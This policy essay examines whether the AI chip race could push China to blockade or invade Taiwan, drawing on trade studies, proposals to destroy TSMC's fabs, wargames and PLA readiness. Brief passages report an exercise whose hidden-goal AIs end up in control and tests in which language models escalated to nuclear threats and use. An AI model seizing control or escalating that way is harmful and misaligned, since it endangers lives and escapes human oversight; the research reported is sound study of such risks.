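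*Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), a peer-reviewed study of whether international crises escalated, found that production chains spread across several countries generally favour peace. It uses semiconductors to illustrate why. The study relies on qualitative comparative analysis, which compares cases to find combinations of conditions that tend to accompany a given outcome. This method can reveal a pattern without showing that supply chains caused the restraint. Few past crises, if any, involved a product as vital and as concentrated as advanced chips, so the result may not carry over to Taiwan.

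*The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that more trade between countries reduces both the probability and the intensity of conflict. If so, China's trade as a whole helps to restrain it even where chips do not. Pham and Scholten, by contrast, think that the type of goods matters more than the amount, and point out that Russia invaded Ukraine despite its large energy exports. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* (2026) accepts that dependence also creates weaknesses for rivals to exploit, as China has done by tightening its controls on rare earths.

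The interdependence of the chip supply chain protects Taiwan much better against seizure than against a cutoff of its chip exports. Production fails when one part of the chain is missing, so China would need help from foreign suppliers such as ASML to run captured factories. It could stop Taiwan's chips from reaching the United States without that help.

An attack aimed at denial would still expose China to retaliation. China's chip industry uses foreign machines and American design software, and Western governments could cut off more of both. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China won't have a working EUV machine before 2030, so the threat of a cutoff should remain serious for some years. But it can deter China only while China has supplies to lose. The MATCH Act's limits on servicing would cut off some support in peacetime, leaving Western governments less to withhold in a crisis.

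For this reason, Pham and Scholten want narrow controls on technologies with direct military uses, with expiry dates and clear conditions for removal. They accept that someone who expects the danger of war to peak in the next few years might prefer to keep the technological lead.

### Threats to destroy the fabs

McKinney and Harris (2021), in *Broken Nest*, proposed destroying TSMC's fabs if China invaded, so that Beijing would expect even a successful invasion to leave China worse off. They believed that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened, and that a threat of war between nuclear powers was dangerous and hard to believe.

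In McKinney and Harris's plan, an automatic mechanism might destroy Taiwan's fabs once an invasion was confirmed. The United States and its allies would offer refuge to skilled engineers and prepare an embargo on chip exports to China. Taiwan would also announce plans to fire missiles at mainland fabs, including one of SMIC's in Shanghai. In return for restraint, Washington would assure Beijing that it had no plans to support Taiwanese independence. McKinney and Harris point to Sweden as a precedent. It threatened to wreck its own iron mines during the Second World War to discourage a German attack.

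Several American politicians took up the idea. Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan's chip plants if China invades* (2023) reported that Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Donald Trump, said the United States and its allies would never let China have the factories. He compared this to Britain's attack on the French fleet in 1940, which kept the ships out of German hands. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Trump's Undersecretary of Defense for Policy repeatedly said TSMC fabs should be destroyed*, Elbridge Colby, whom Trump later nominated to run policy at the Pentagon, argued that the decision was too important to leave to Taiwan.

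Moulton caused an outcry in May 2023 when he mentioned the option of telling China that the US would blow up TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. He said at the same event that policymakers were discussing the option and that he was not recommending it, but a clip that omitted these statements spread on Chinese social media. According to Taiwan News, Taiwan's defence minister said the armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of any Taiwanese facility.

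The proposal has practical problems. Taiwan would have to convince Beijing that it would wreck its own most valuable industry, possibly while Taiwan still hoped to win. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* points out that Taiwan's armed forces need advanced chips for their own missiles. Yadav and Reason add that Taiwanese people might take American advice to destroy the fabs as a sign that help was not coming, and that the United States would have less reason to retake the island once they were gone. They find quiet sabotage more believable than demolition. Evacuating key staff would also be difficult because someone would have to identify the irreplaceable people in advance and persuade them to leave.

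The Council on Foreign Relations considers destroying the fabs unnecessary, because Washington could stop them by ordering American companies to withdraw their support. Talk of bombing them also helps Chinese propagandists tell the Taiwanese that America sees the island as a pawn. Eric Chan of the US Air Force doubts that the threat of destroying the fabs would deter Beijing at all, since losing the chip industry would be minor compared with the other losses from a war. Cliff mostly agrees, noting that China's exports to the United States and Japan alone are worth more than $600 billion a year, but he thinks any additional loss would add a little deterrence.

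The threat to destroy TSMC would discourage an invader who wanted the fabs, but it would help one who wanted nobody to have them, as China might if its motive is to slow American AI. In the earlier model, China attacks when taking Taiwan is worth 36 and the AI motive adds 6, because the total of 42 exceeds the 40 it would lose in a war. If the threat makes Taiwan worth 3 less to Beijing, the total falls to 39 and China stays at peace.

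But destroying the fabs would also lengthen the American chip shortage, because TSMC could not restart them after the war. If an attack therefore improved China's chances in the AI race by 0.3 instead of 0.2, the AI motive would grow from 6 to 9, the total would return to 42, and China would attack. These numbers are only illustrative, but a threat designed for 2021, when TSMC was China's most important chip supplier, could have the opposite effect in an AI race. The threat would work best if China wanted the fabs for itself or still needed their chips for its phones and cars.

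### A takeover that keeps TSMC working

Collins and Erickson describe a way for China to get the fabs without fighting. China would begin with a quarantine, raising and lowering the pressure so that Washington found it hard to justify using force. Fearing a massive attack, Taipei would agree to a settlement that left Taiwan self-governing in name but gave Chinese state-controlled companies a controlling stake in TSMC. They compare this to Nazi Germany's takeover of the Škoda arms works in Czechoslovakia just before the Second World War.

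In the AI race, this would be much better for China than an invasion. The machines would be undamaged and the engineers still at work. ASML and other suppliers might continue to serve TSMC, because cutting it off would cause a severe chip shortage in their own countries. Beijing could then reserve the best chips for Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. It could make foreign customers accept its control of Taiwan or share their designs, and it would probably stop TSMC from investing in more advanced plants abroad. Collins and Erickson expect that American export controls would collapse.

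Collins and Erickson also explain how the plan could fail. Taiwan's government could take a "golden share" in TSMC, which would let it veto any sale of control. American authorities could cancel share purchases made under military pressure, and would have a strong legal basis for doing so because US-based investors held 41% of the TSMC shares traded in Taipei and 68% of those traded in New York. Allied governments could stop supplying the company, and its staff could refuse to work for Beijing. The United States could also break the quarantine by force, though Collins and Erickson think a nuclear-armed China would be much harder to confront than Iraq was in 1991.

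For the plan to work, Taiwan would have to surrender its most valuable company before losing a war, and the United States would have to let Beijing control most of America's supply of AI chips. Even peaceful unification might not give China free use of the fabs, because Washington could extend its export controls to the island, according to Bloomberg Economics. A takeover under threat would give Washington more reason to do so, unless it was already too afraid of losing the chips to act.

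## What wargames show

In a wargame, people play governments or armies, make decisions in turn, and learn the results from a referee or a set of rules. Some designers simulate a race to build advanced AI and let the players decide whether Taiwan matters. These players have fairly often attacked Taiwan for its chips. Other designers simulate a war over Taiwan and usually start it themselves. The cause of that war is either older than the AI race or not stated.

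### Intelligence Rising

In a session of the role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising that TIME watched, a moderator announced that an American ban on chip exports had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The 12 players were former officials, academics and AI researchers, and they reached that point within about an hour. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games of the exercise, played between September 2020 and July 2024 and totalling almost 200 hours.

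Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, which represents two years, a team may take two policy actions of almost any kind, and it divides its research effort among the branches of a technology tree. Teams commit to their moves before learning what the others have chosen, and they can keep their moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, using dice and each team's scores for military, cyber and "soft" power. The most advanced technology on the tree is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that builds it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

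Taiwan came up often in these games but rarely decided them. In about a third of the most recent ones, computing power was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, and the Chinese military invaded and took over TSMC's fabs. China also sometimes blockaded the island's chip exports. Losing the chips set American companies back a long way but didn't stop them. The United States responded, and the game's score for global stability fell, even when the two sides kept the fighting contained.

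This game gives more support than any other to the idea that AI competition could cause a Taiwan crisis, because the players chose to attack and the designers had not written an invasion into the plot. But the rules make an attack more attractive to players than it would be to leaders in Beijing. Players know that the technology tree ends in AI that transforms the world. In the earlier model, where China attacks if *b* × *d* × *V* + *T* exceeds *C*, this gives them a *b* of 1 instead of 0.3, which raises the AI term from 6 to 20. With a *T* of 20, the total is 40, exactly the cost of war. A player who takes that cost slightly less seriously than a real leader would, because nobody dies in a game, will attack.

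The two-year turns also help the attacker. In the earlier worked example, cutting off Taiwan's chips does little in four months, but after two years it leaves American companies with about a third of the compute they would otherwise have had. A Chinese team that attacks in one turn can therefore expect a large effect by the next. Facilitators have also sometimes allowed China to restart and use the captured fabs. A real invader would probably find that much harder without foreign parts, software and engineers.

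The game may overstate American dependence on Taiwan in one respect. The first fab at TSMC's Arizona site has made chips in volume since late 2024, but the facilitators had assumed that production there would start in 2026 or 2027, and they worried when the date seemed to slip to 2028. They were right that the site would have far less capacity than TSMC's plants in Taiwan.

Chinese teams more often used other ways to catch up. Theft of AI models or the methods behind them was among the most common events across the games. Teams hacked each other, bribed employees and sabotaged research, often in secret, and the victims tended to find out late. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of a cyber operation by China and Tencent against Alphabet. Military power seldom mattered much before the last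 stage of a game. The frequent theft and sabotage fit the earlier argument that both are cheaper than an invasion, although players who could steal the leader's work still invaded Taiwan in a fair number of games.

China sometimes responded violently out of fear of losing the race, but also when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. Players usually portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one. Such a government might attack to slow down a project it considered reckless, even if it had no hope of winning the race itself.

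The facilitators became more worried about war after the games. They now think a good outcome often requires an agreement, made before anyone builds the most powerful AI, that guarantees the survival of both democratic and non-democratic governments. Taiwan is an obstacle to such an agreement because China would be promising to respect other states' autonomy while claiming that Taiwan is not a state. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the island's status among the disputes that could block an agreement. The dispute could therefore make the AI race harder to settle even if the race never leads to an attack on Taiwan.

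The figure of a third is uncertain. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say how many games count as "most recent". If there were 15, and China seized the fabs in five, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 12% and 62%. The three facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. They also helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote up the results, as they acknowledge. Many players came from groups already interested in AI risk, and at least 39 games included people who worked in AI or were training to do so. Such people have probably heard that Taiwan's chip supply is a weak point in the American lead, and some would think of attacking it for that reason alone.

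### The AI Futures and RAND exercises

The AI Futures Project runs a tabletop exercise based on the same ideas as its scenario *AI 2027*, and about 25 such exercises informed the scenario. Players act as the American and Chinese governments, the leading AI companies, safety researchers, Europe and the AI systems. The person playing the AIs draws the AIs' goals at random, so the other players do not know whether the AIs are loyal or hostile. The project has not published a count of how often China moves against Taiwan in these exercises.

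In one variant, the players gave China a capable leadership that considered both American dominance and the risk of human extinction unacceptable. Such a leadership is close to one that the hawks of *AI 2027* might persuade. The game began about nine months before superintelligence. China pressed for a pause but had little to offer the United States, which had more compute and more allies. Even Brazil, a trading partner, was afraid to support the Chinese proposal. The AIs ended up in control. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, but it had little time.

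An attack on Taiwan would probably not have rescued the Chinese team. In the earlier worked example, where the United States loses 80% of its new supply and China loses nothing, an attack on the first day would leave American companies with 36% less compute after nine months, but still more than four times as much as China. The Chinese team might have used the threat of an attack to get a treaty, but it would have been threatening war for a fairly modest delay.

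During the same game, conventional missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's compute, which made Taiwan far more important. Normally a month's chip production adds about 7% to the existing stock of AI compute. If strikes destroyed 80% of the stock, the same month's production would equal 35% of what was left, and whoever received it would gain ground quickly. The game suggests that an attack on data centres could lead to an attack on the fabs, because the side that had lost its data centres would badly need new chips and its enemy would want to cut off the supply. The race scenarios mostly treat the two attacks as alternatives.

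In another variant, a cautious and competent American government proposed an international pause. China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits, and the humans won easily. The two sessions differed in many ways besides the American attitude, so they are not a controlled comparison, but they suggest that whether a worried China has reason to consider force depends heavily on what Washington offers it.

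RAND has run more AI exercises than either group, but mostly to study American decisions. Girven counts 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios on RAND's Infinite Potential platform, with more than 1,400 player hours in all. At two hours a run, that works out at 13 or 14 players each time. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a report on a series called Two Moonshots, describes the format. Participants face a sudden crisis that is also a sign of where AI may be heading, and a simulated National Security Advisor leads them through what it means for the United States and how to respond. Such an exercise can reveal that American officials would be unprepared for a Chinese move, but not how likely China is to make one, because the organisers write China's part in advance.

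### Games about a war over Taiwan

The best-known public wargame about Taiwan starts with a Chinese invasion in 2026. Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) ran it 24 times for CSIS and describe it in *The First Battle of the Next War*. They used earlier campaigns and weapons data to write rules for how many ships get through, how many aircraft survive on the ground and how fast troops advance. They then varied assumptions such as whether Japan lets American forces fight from its bases.

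China failed to conquer Taiwan in most of the games, but all sides suffered heavy losses. The United States typically lost two aircraft carriers, 10 to 20 other large warships and several hundred aircraft, and about 3,200 Americans were killed in three weeks. China lost about 10,000 troops, 155 combat aircraft and 138 major ships. China won when Taiwan had to fight without outside help.

These results are discouraging for a Chinese leader who wants to take Taiwan, but less so for one who only wants to stop the supply of chips. Even a successful defence left the island without electricity or basic services and with a badly damaged economy. Chip fabs cannot run under those conditions, so China could lose the war and much of its navy and still cut off most of America's new AI chips for a long time.

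*Lights Out?* (2025), by the same researchers, reports 26 games about a Chinese blockade. China's options ranged from boarding merchant ships, through using submarines and mines, to open war. In most games the designers fixed how far each side would go so that they could compare the results, and in a few the players chose. Energy was Taiwan's greatest weakness. Without imports, it would run out of natural gas in about ten days, coal in about seven weeks and oil in about twenty weeks. Convoys could bring in enough to keep the island going, but the escorts and merchant ships would suffer heavy losses if China attacked them. Cancian and colleagues concluded that a blockade would be damaging and risky for China, because either side could easily escalate.

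Whatever the reason for a blockade, Taiwan's government would have to ration power within weeks, because gas generates more than two-fifths of the island's electricity, and decide how much to give the fabs. A blockade could therefore stop chip production before any missile hit a factory and while some cargo ships were still getting through. The United States might lose its chip supply in stages, first as finished chips stopped leaving Taiwan and then as power ran short, rather than in the sudden cut of 80% or more that the earlier calculations assumed.

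Neither CSIS study gives AI as a reason for China's decision to invade or blockade Taiwan. The designers wanted to know whether such an operation would work, so they assumed that China attempted one. Their results therefore help in estimating a war's losses and the damage to chip production, but not in judging whether the AI race could start a war.

In August 2025, Jeffrey Michaels and Michael John Williams invited 25 experts to Syracuse University to plan, from Beijing's side, how to take Taiwan. Most of the participants lived in the United States, according to *A Wargame to Take Taiwan, from China’s Perspective* (Michaels and Williams, 2025). The group included former officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and Britain's Cabinet Office, and about half had expertise in the Chinese military or the Communist Party. Over two days they had to work out how much force would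 make Taiwan surrender without bringing in the Americans, what terms Taipei might accept, and how Beijing would govern afterwards.

Before the game, most participants assumed that China would open a war with a surprise attack on American forces, like Pearl Harbor. Once they were planning as China, they saw little sense in it. An American president would find it hard to go to war if no Americans had been attacked, and Beijing could exploit that. They also had doubts about the PLA, which has not fought a major conflict since 1979 and has never attempted a large amphibious assault.

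The players debated three options most: a limited missile attack followed by an ultimatum, a gradual escalation that spared US forces, and an opening strike on those forces. The plan that seemed most plausible combined precise strikes on Taiwan's military with generous terms of surrender. Taiwan would keep its local autonomy and democratic institutions if it gave in, and would face devastation if it refused. The players readily saw that the Taiwanese might not believe this offer, because China had made similar promises to Hong Kong and then cracked down on it. The group split on a blockade. Some saw it as an ideal way to apply pressure, while others thought it would draw in the US Navy and give Taiwan time to prepare.

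Participants also disagreed about timing. Some thought China had to act within the decade, while the military balance favoured it, and others cited Xi's age as a reason to act soon. Still others thought China could wait because the balance would keep improving, Taiwan's economy was becoming more dependent on the mainland, and young Taiwanese lacked their parents' hostility to communism. That last point is hard to reconcile with the polls on Taiwanese identity.

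AI and chips appear nowhere in Michaels and Williams' account, as a reason either to attack or to hurry. This is modest evidence against the hawks' argument. The organisers asked the experts how China would take Taiwan, and asking why might have produced different answers. Specialists on China and defence would also be less inclined to think of AI than the people who play Intelligence Rising. But the argument about timing was a natural place to say that the American lead in AI was growing, and apparently nobody stressed the point enough for it to be included.

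The favoured plan also fits the older motive of winning Taiwan over better than it fits an AI motive. A government that wanted to deny chips to the United States could destroy the fabs on the first day, but one hoping to win Taiwan over with easy terms would have good reason to leave the island's most valuable industry alone. If the plan worked, Beijing would gain influence over a functioning TSMC, much as in the takeover that Collins and Erickson describe. That influence would be very valuable in the AI race, but it need not have been the reason for the campaign.

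### AI in a crisis that has already begun

Other games are about what AI does after a crisis starts. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider has led one of them at Stanford University's Hoover Institution for several years. The journalist Joshua Keating played a Chinese general in it. He and his fellow players, who were political staffers and China specialists from both American parties, advised Xi Jinping as vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission.

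*How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a crisis that begins when the United States announces a package of anti-aircraft and anti-ship missiles for Taiwan. China holds large exercises, and the United States sends an aircraft carrier to lead exercises with Australia and Japan. A Chinese maritime militia then fires on an American helicopter, but nobody is hurt. The Chinese naval commander asks permission to switch on a new AI system that can coordinate the defences of every ship in the region, tell friend from foe and fire at threats. The system was 95% accurate in tests but has never been used in combat.

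Keating's group switched the system on but required a human to give the final order to fire. A few days later it malfunctioned and fired anyway, killing American service members. US ships began patrolling with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence reported that the president was close to announcing an alliance with Taiwan and basing troops there. Every group that played kept the human in control, however dangerous the crisis became.

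The crisis starts with an American arms sale, and such sales have angered Beijing for decades. AI then makes the crisis much worse. The malfunction is also part of the script, so the game shows how people react to such an accident but not how often one would occur. Still, it describes how AI could turn a Taiwan crisis into a war between two countries that have bought weapons like those in the game, even if nobody cares who builds superintelligence first.

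*Human vs. Machine* (2024) uses nearly the same story as Schneider's game, with American missiles for Taiwan in May 2026 and large Chinese exercises in June. It compares the decisions of 214 national security experts with those of language models told to simulate teams of human players. People and models agreed on the broad course of action but differed a good deal in the details, and the models could be more aggressive. The models were also poor at imitating different kinds of people. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices.

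AI models have behaved more alarmingly in other tests. Keating cites a King's College London study from February 2026 in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were very likely to make nuclear threats and use tactical nuclear weapons in simulated wars. Schneider found similar behaviour when chatbots played her game, although other researchers have got calmer decisions by changing the instructions. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries in a bitter border dispute. They argue that researchers do not yet know what makes such models escalate and ought to find out. Until they do, a model's choice to invade Taiwan would be poor evidence of what Chinese leaders would do, since it might result from the wording of the prompt or the many war stories in the model's training data.

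In CSIS's wargame *Red Kraken*, an AI agent played Beijing and a bipartisan group of Americans played Washington. The designers trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The game opens in the summer of 2027, when the hawks in *AI 2027* also make their case. The PLA is holding its largest exercise yet around Taiwan, in effect a quarantine, and US intelligence has detected preparations for cyberattacks on American transport. Each side has a limited number of tokens for attacking or defending ten kinds of target, including ports, freight railways and airports. China aims to delay American troops and turn the American public against intervention.

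An agent built from past operations may be a reasonable guide to Chinese methods. It would be much less useful for predicting a new motive, because no documented cyber operation shows a decision to fight over superintelligence. In any case, the designers have already decided whether the agent will threaten Taiwan.

James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told Keating that if AI put American forces on course to win a war over Taiwan quickly, China might feel pressure to use nuclear weapons at once. Leaders who foresaw this would have a reason to avoid war, but they might instead decide to fight soon, before the Americans gained such an advantage. This is the same preventive logic, applied to battlefield weapons instead of superintelligence.

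### What the games can say about causes

The table compares how each crisis begins.

| Game | Who plays | What starts the crisis | AI or chips as a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Mostly people interested in AI, largely in Britain | Players' own moves | Yes, in about a third of the most recent games |
| AI Futures exercise | Players as governments, companies and AIs | A race close to superintelligence | AI drives the conflict; no count for Taiwan |
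| CSIS invasion game | Military and policy specialists | Designers assume an invasion | No |
| CSIS blockade game | Military and policy specialists | Designers assume a blockade | No |
| Syracuse | 25 experts, mostly from the United States | Organisers ask for a plan to take Taiwan | None reported |
| Hoover | National security experts and staffers | US arms for Taiwan | No, but an AI weapon makes it worse |
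| CSIS cyber game | Americans against an AI agent | A huge Chinese exercise | No |

Michaels and Williams point out that American wargames usually open with a Chinese attack on US forces because it is otherwise difficult to get the two countries fighting. Designers choose this opening to save time, but people who have watched many such games may come to think it is likely.

A wargame that begins with an invasion provides no evidence about what would cause one. An analyst who thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI race would lead Beijing to attack Taiwan should still think so after all 24 games in the CSIS study, because the players would have faced an invasion on the first day whether or not the race would cause one. For the same reason, the absence of an AI motive in those games is not evidence that Beijing would lack one.

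Intelligence Rising does better because the Chinese team can leave Taiwan alone, and usually does. But its players start out believing that AI will be decisive, and Chinese leaders may not believe this. At best, the figure of a third applies to a government that is sure of it. If there were a 30% chance that China's leaders would become sure, and if they then behaved like the players, the chance of an attack for chips would be about 10% over the period a game covers, which is most of a decade. Both steps are shaky, because real leaders would have more to lose than the players and could also attack for chips without being certain about AI.

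Few of the people who make China's decisions in these games have experience of making them in real life. Of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States, six in continental Europe, one in Singapore and the rest online. Many of the players felt less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that players who felt confident were not necessarily accurate. Even Americans had trouble switching between a Democratic president and a Republican one. The Syracuse group knew far more about China, but Michaels and Williams admit that its members may have overcorrected for what they saw as American misunderstandings.

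Playing the other side can still expose mistakes that an analyst would miss. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Michael Swaine (2026) recalls a closed-door Sino-American crisis simulation he helped to organise, in which the American team believed it was showing restraint while the Chinese team saw it as preparing for combat. Similarly, in an AI race, Washington could move forces towards Taiwan to protect its chip supply, and Beijing might take this as support for independence. The race would then have helped to cause a crisis even though China had no intention of taking the chips.

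A better test of the AI motive would combine the two families of game. Expert players would get the full history of the Taiwan dispute and a realistic account of the losses a war would cause. Half of the groups, chosen at random, would also learn that the United States was pulling ahead in AI, and the organisers would compare how often the two halves attacked. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40% in the rate of attack, they would need about 80 games with the AI information and 80 without it, compared with 93 games in Intelligence Rising and the two CSIS studies combined.

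## Whether China could act quickly enough

In *AI 2027*, China's hawks argue for action against Taiwan in August 2027. If China's leaders took their advice, the PLA would have four months to prepare an attack, launch it and stop the supply of chips before superintelligence arrived. Published estimates suggest that the PLA could not invade Taiwan that quickly. It could probably blockade the island or bomb the fabs within weeks, but neither would be likely to give Beijing control of Taiwan.

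### The calendar for an invasion

In *How We Would Know When China Is Preparing to Invade Taiwan*, Culver (2022), who had spent 35 years at the CIA, mostly on East Asia, estimated how long before a landing China's preparations would begin. At least a year ahead, he expected Chinese factories to start making many more missiles and rockets. Six to twelve months ahead, the PLA would stop discharging soldiers, as it did in 2007 before elections in Taiwan. Three to six months ahead, it would suspend most regular training and overhaul nearly all its major equipment.

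The Communist Party would order its first national mobilisation since 1979 at least three or four months before an invasion. Officials would requisition ferries, car carriers, aircraft, trains and trucks. A leaked transcript of a mobilisation exercise in Guangdong province alone covers almost 1,000 ships, 20 airports and hundreds of thousands of people. The Washington Times (2024) reported very similar timings from another analyst, Devin Thorne, though Thorne may have drawn on Culver's.

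The weather could add to the delay. *Chinese Reluctance to Invade Taiwan and its Policy Implications* (Thompson, 2026) names April and October as the best months for a landing. If Beijing decided to invade in August 2027 and needed four months to mobilise, the PLA would be ready in December and would probably wait until April 2028. If mobilisation took a year, the PLA would probably wait until October 2028.

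In the race ending of *AI 2027*, superintelligence would already have existed for four months by the earlier date. The slowdown ending gives China slightly more time, since it and the United States don't sign their treaty until July 2028.

The United States would gain from the wait. At the growth rate in the earlier example, American companies would increase their compute by 72% between August 2027 and April 2028. A visible four-month mobilisation would also give TSMC time to finish and ship nearly every AI chip that was in production when the mobilisation began.

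China may already have done some of the work that Culver placed in the final year of preparations. Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, reports that China has been building more than 800 offensive missiles a year and has spent years modifying civilian ferries for landings. Chinese leaders could also start preparing early. In *AI 2027*, Party members first discuss an attack in mid-2026, and a government that began preparing then could have been ready when the hawks spoke. But early preparation would have alarmed Washington and disrupted China's economy a year before its leaders knew how large the American lead would become.

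China could act quickly enough if it were already preparing to invade for older reasons, as in *AI 2027*. News about AI could then lead it to invade sooner, but four months would hardly be enough time to prepare an invasion from scratch.

### How much warning others would get

Officials often describe a much faster threat. According to the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the PLA's forces opposite Taiwan can challenge the island in the air, on land and at sea "with minimal warning". Babel's *China has increased its capability for a surprise attack on Taiwan*, a summary of a Financial Times report, quotes a senior Taiwanese officer who thinks the PLA can switch to combat very quickly because its troops train constantly and are based near ports.

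Taiwan's defence minister, Wellington Koo, also believes that the warning time for a Chinese attack is getting shorter. *Taiwan says warning time for any China attack is shortening* (Blanchard, 2026) describes five days of drills in June to test whether Taiwanese units could respond at once. In some of its drills, Taiwan now assumes that China suddenly turns a routine exercise into an attack.

Such exercises are now large enough that they could hide considerable preparation for an attack. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, said in 2025 that the PLA's summer exercise had grown from one brigade in 2021 to six in 2022 and 42 in 2024 (Defense One, 2025). The 2024 exercise also involved 150 naval vessels and 200 landing craft. Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense's *Enemy Threats and R.O.C. Armed Forces Preparedness* (2025) counts three or four joint combat patrols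 around the island each month and warns that they could turn into war.

These officials and Culver are mostly describing different operations. The PLA could fire missiles or surround Taiwan with little warning, but it would need months to assemble an army that could conquer the island and the means to supply that army there. The Washington Times (2025) points out that Russia also used exercises as cover when it massed troops around Ukraine. The United States still detected the build-up and released intelligence about it almost four months before the invasion.

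China would find some preparations very hard to hide. Culver lists field hospitals near the ports, public blood drives, cancelled leave, travel bans for important workers and a rush to bring Chinese money home. Janes, a defence intelligence company, tracks whether Beijing is preparing its public for war. It rated that sign "high" in June 2025 and "moderate" in February 2026.

Other signs are becoming less clear. Wang, Bernardo and colleagues warn in *China Is Rehearsing More Than Amphibious Landings* (2026) that a fleet of civilian ships loading at many small ports would look much like ordinary trade. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) describes at least 23 flights in which a Chinese military drone transmitted the identities of other aircraft, including once that of a British fighter. Such tricks might confuse an enemy for the first minutes or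 hours of a war, but they would not conceal a national mobilisation.

### Getting an army across the strait

The strait is about 110 miles wide, and the Pentagon is almost certain that the Chinese navy does not have enough ships of its own to carry a large invasion force across it. The Pentagon also sees no sign that the navy is greatly expanding its fleet of landing ships. China's army has six amphibious brigades, and the Pentagon expects four marine brigades to join them. Most other troops would have to arrive by air or follow on ships not built for beach assaults.

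China would rely on its merchant fleet to help land its forces. Wang and colleagues used satellite images and ship-tracking data to follow an exercise in August 2025. Civilian ferries launched amphibious vehicles offshore, and civilian landing craft unloaded directly onto a beach. Other vessels helped hovercraft set up a floating causeway. The ships then dispersed to several bays further north. The exercise covered about 360 kilometres of coast, roughly the length of western Taiwan. Vehicles also drove around fish-farm rafts, which Chinese crews had often cleared away before earlier drills. Taiwan's shallows are crowded with such rafts.

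China has also built barges that link together into a bridge from deep water to the shore, much like the artificial harbours the Allies used in Normandy. These could let an invader unload tanks without first capturing a port. But the ferries and barges would be large, slow targets, and in August 2025 they were not under fire and the sea was fairly calm. Wang and colleagues think China has not yet solved the problem of invading Taiwan, but is working through its parts systematically.

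The PLA would need control of the air and sea to protect the crossing, and it has a large advantage in missiles and airfields. Shugart cites Pentagon figures of 1,300 medium-range and 550 intermediate-range ballistic missiles, which can reach targets across the region. By his count, China has built more than 400 hardened aircraft shelters over the past decade or so, while the US Air Force has built 22 in the region. American aircraft parked in the open would be easy to destroy.

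The United States, however, has the advantage underwater. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a CSIS study based partly on interviews with foreign officers who have encountered the PLA, describes submarine and anti-submarine warfare as an Achilles' heel of the Chinese navy. In Brookings' *Who holds the advantage*, Culver also gives the United States a significant lead in submarines. A few months of urgent preparation could add ferries to China's invasion fleet but would do little to protect them from torpedoes.

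### What the purges have done

Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign has removed many of the people who would run an operation against Taiwan. The Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, has gone from seven members to two active ones, including Xi himself, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters report. US officials told Reuters that the campaign had delayed the PLA's preparations and was a main reason they now consider an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely. China's exercises in 2025 were smaller and less threatening than in previous years, and they recovered only somewhat in 2026.

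Jones and colleagues expect the purges to make the PLA less effective in combat. They cannot tell whether the new commanders are good at fighting or were chosen mainly for loyalty. The corruption itself may have left the PLA with defective weapons, false training certificates and invented maintenance records. Each unit also has a military commander and a political commissar, who could disagree or wait for each other when they needed to act fast.

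The Pentagon nevertheless concluded that China was still making progress towards its 2027 goals. *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) describes disruption and progress at the same time. Shipyards can deliver vessels on schedule while the staff who must coordinate them are new to their jobs. The purges therefore hamper a landing the most, because it is the slowest of China's options and depends heavily on that coordination. A coast guard patrol or a missile strike planned years ago needs much less of it.

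Officers who owe their posts to loyalty may hesitate to tell Xi that the PLA isn't ready, and false records would make it harder for him to find out. Both could make a bad decision more likely. For now, the Pentagon believes that Chinese leaders are unsure whether the PLA could seize Taiwan while holding off the United States.

### Whether China could win

Analysts who agree on most of these facts draw different conclusions from them. Dennis Blair, a former commander of US forces in the Pacific, argued in Foreign Affairs that China cannot conquer Taiwan. According to Semafor's *China's limited defense capacity*, he compared China's maritime power to that of France, Japan or Britain, and thought the army generals who dominate the PLA know very little about war at sea. He also believes new military technology favours the defenders. According to Domino Theory, he claims that China consistently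 loses in Pentagon wargames that include both countries' most secret weapons.

Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, replied that China may already have a credible path to success. By his count, its navy has more than twice as many warships as those of France, Japan and Britain combined, not counting its coast guard, militia and land-based missiles. He thinks Blair treated the shortage of landing ships as decisive and overlooked the ferries. He accepts that an invasion would be extremely difficult and might fail, but argues that this uncertainty is a poor reason to rule out a Chinese victory.

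Shugart is right about that, and outsiders can check most of his figures, unlike those from classified wargames. But the numbers of ships and missiles are weak evidence of how well a force would use them. The weaknesses Jones and colleagues describe would matter most in the kind of long, complicated operation that Shugart thinks China could attempt.

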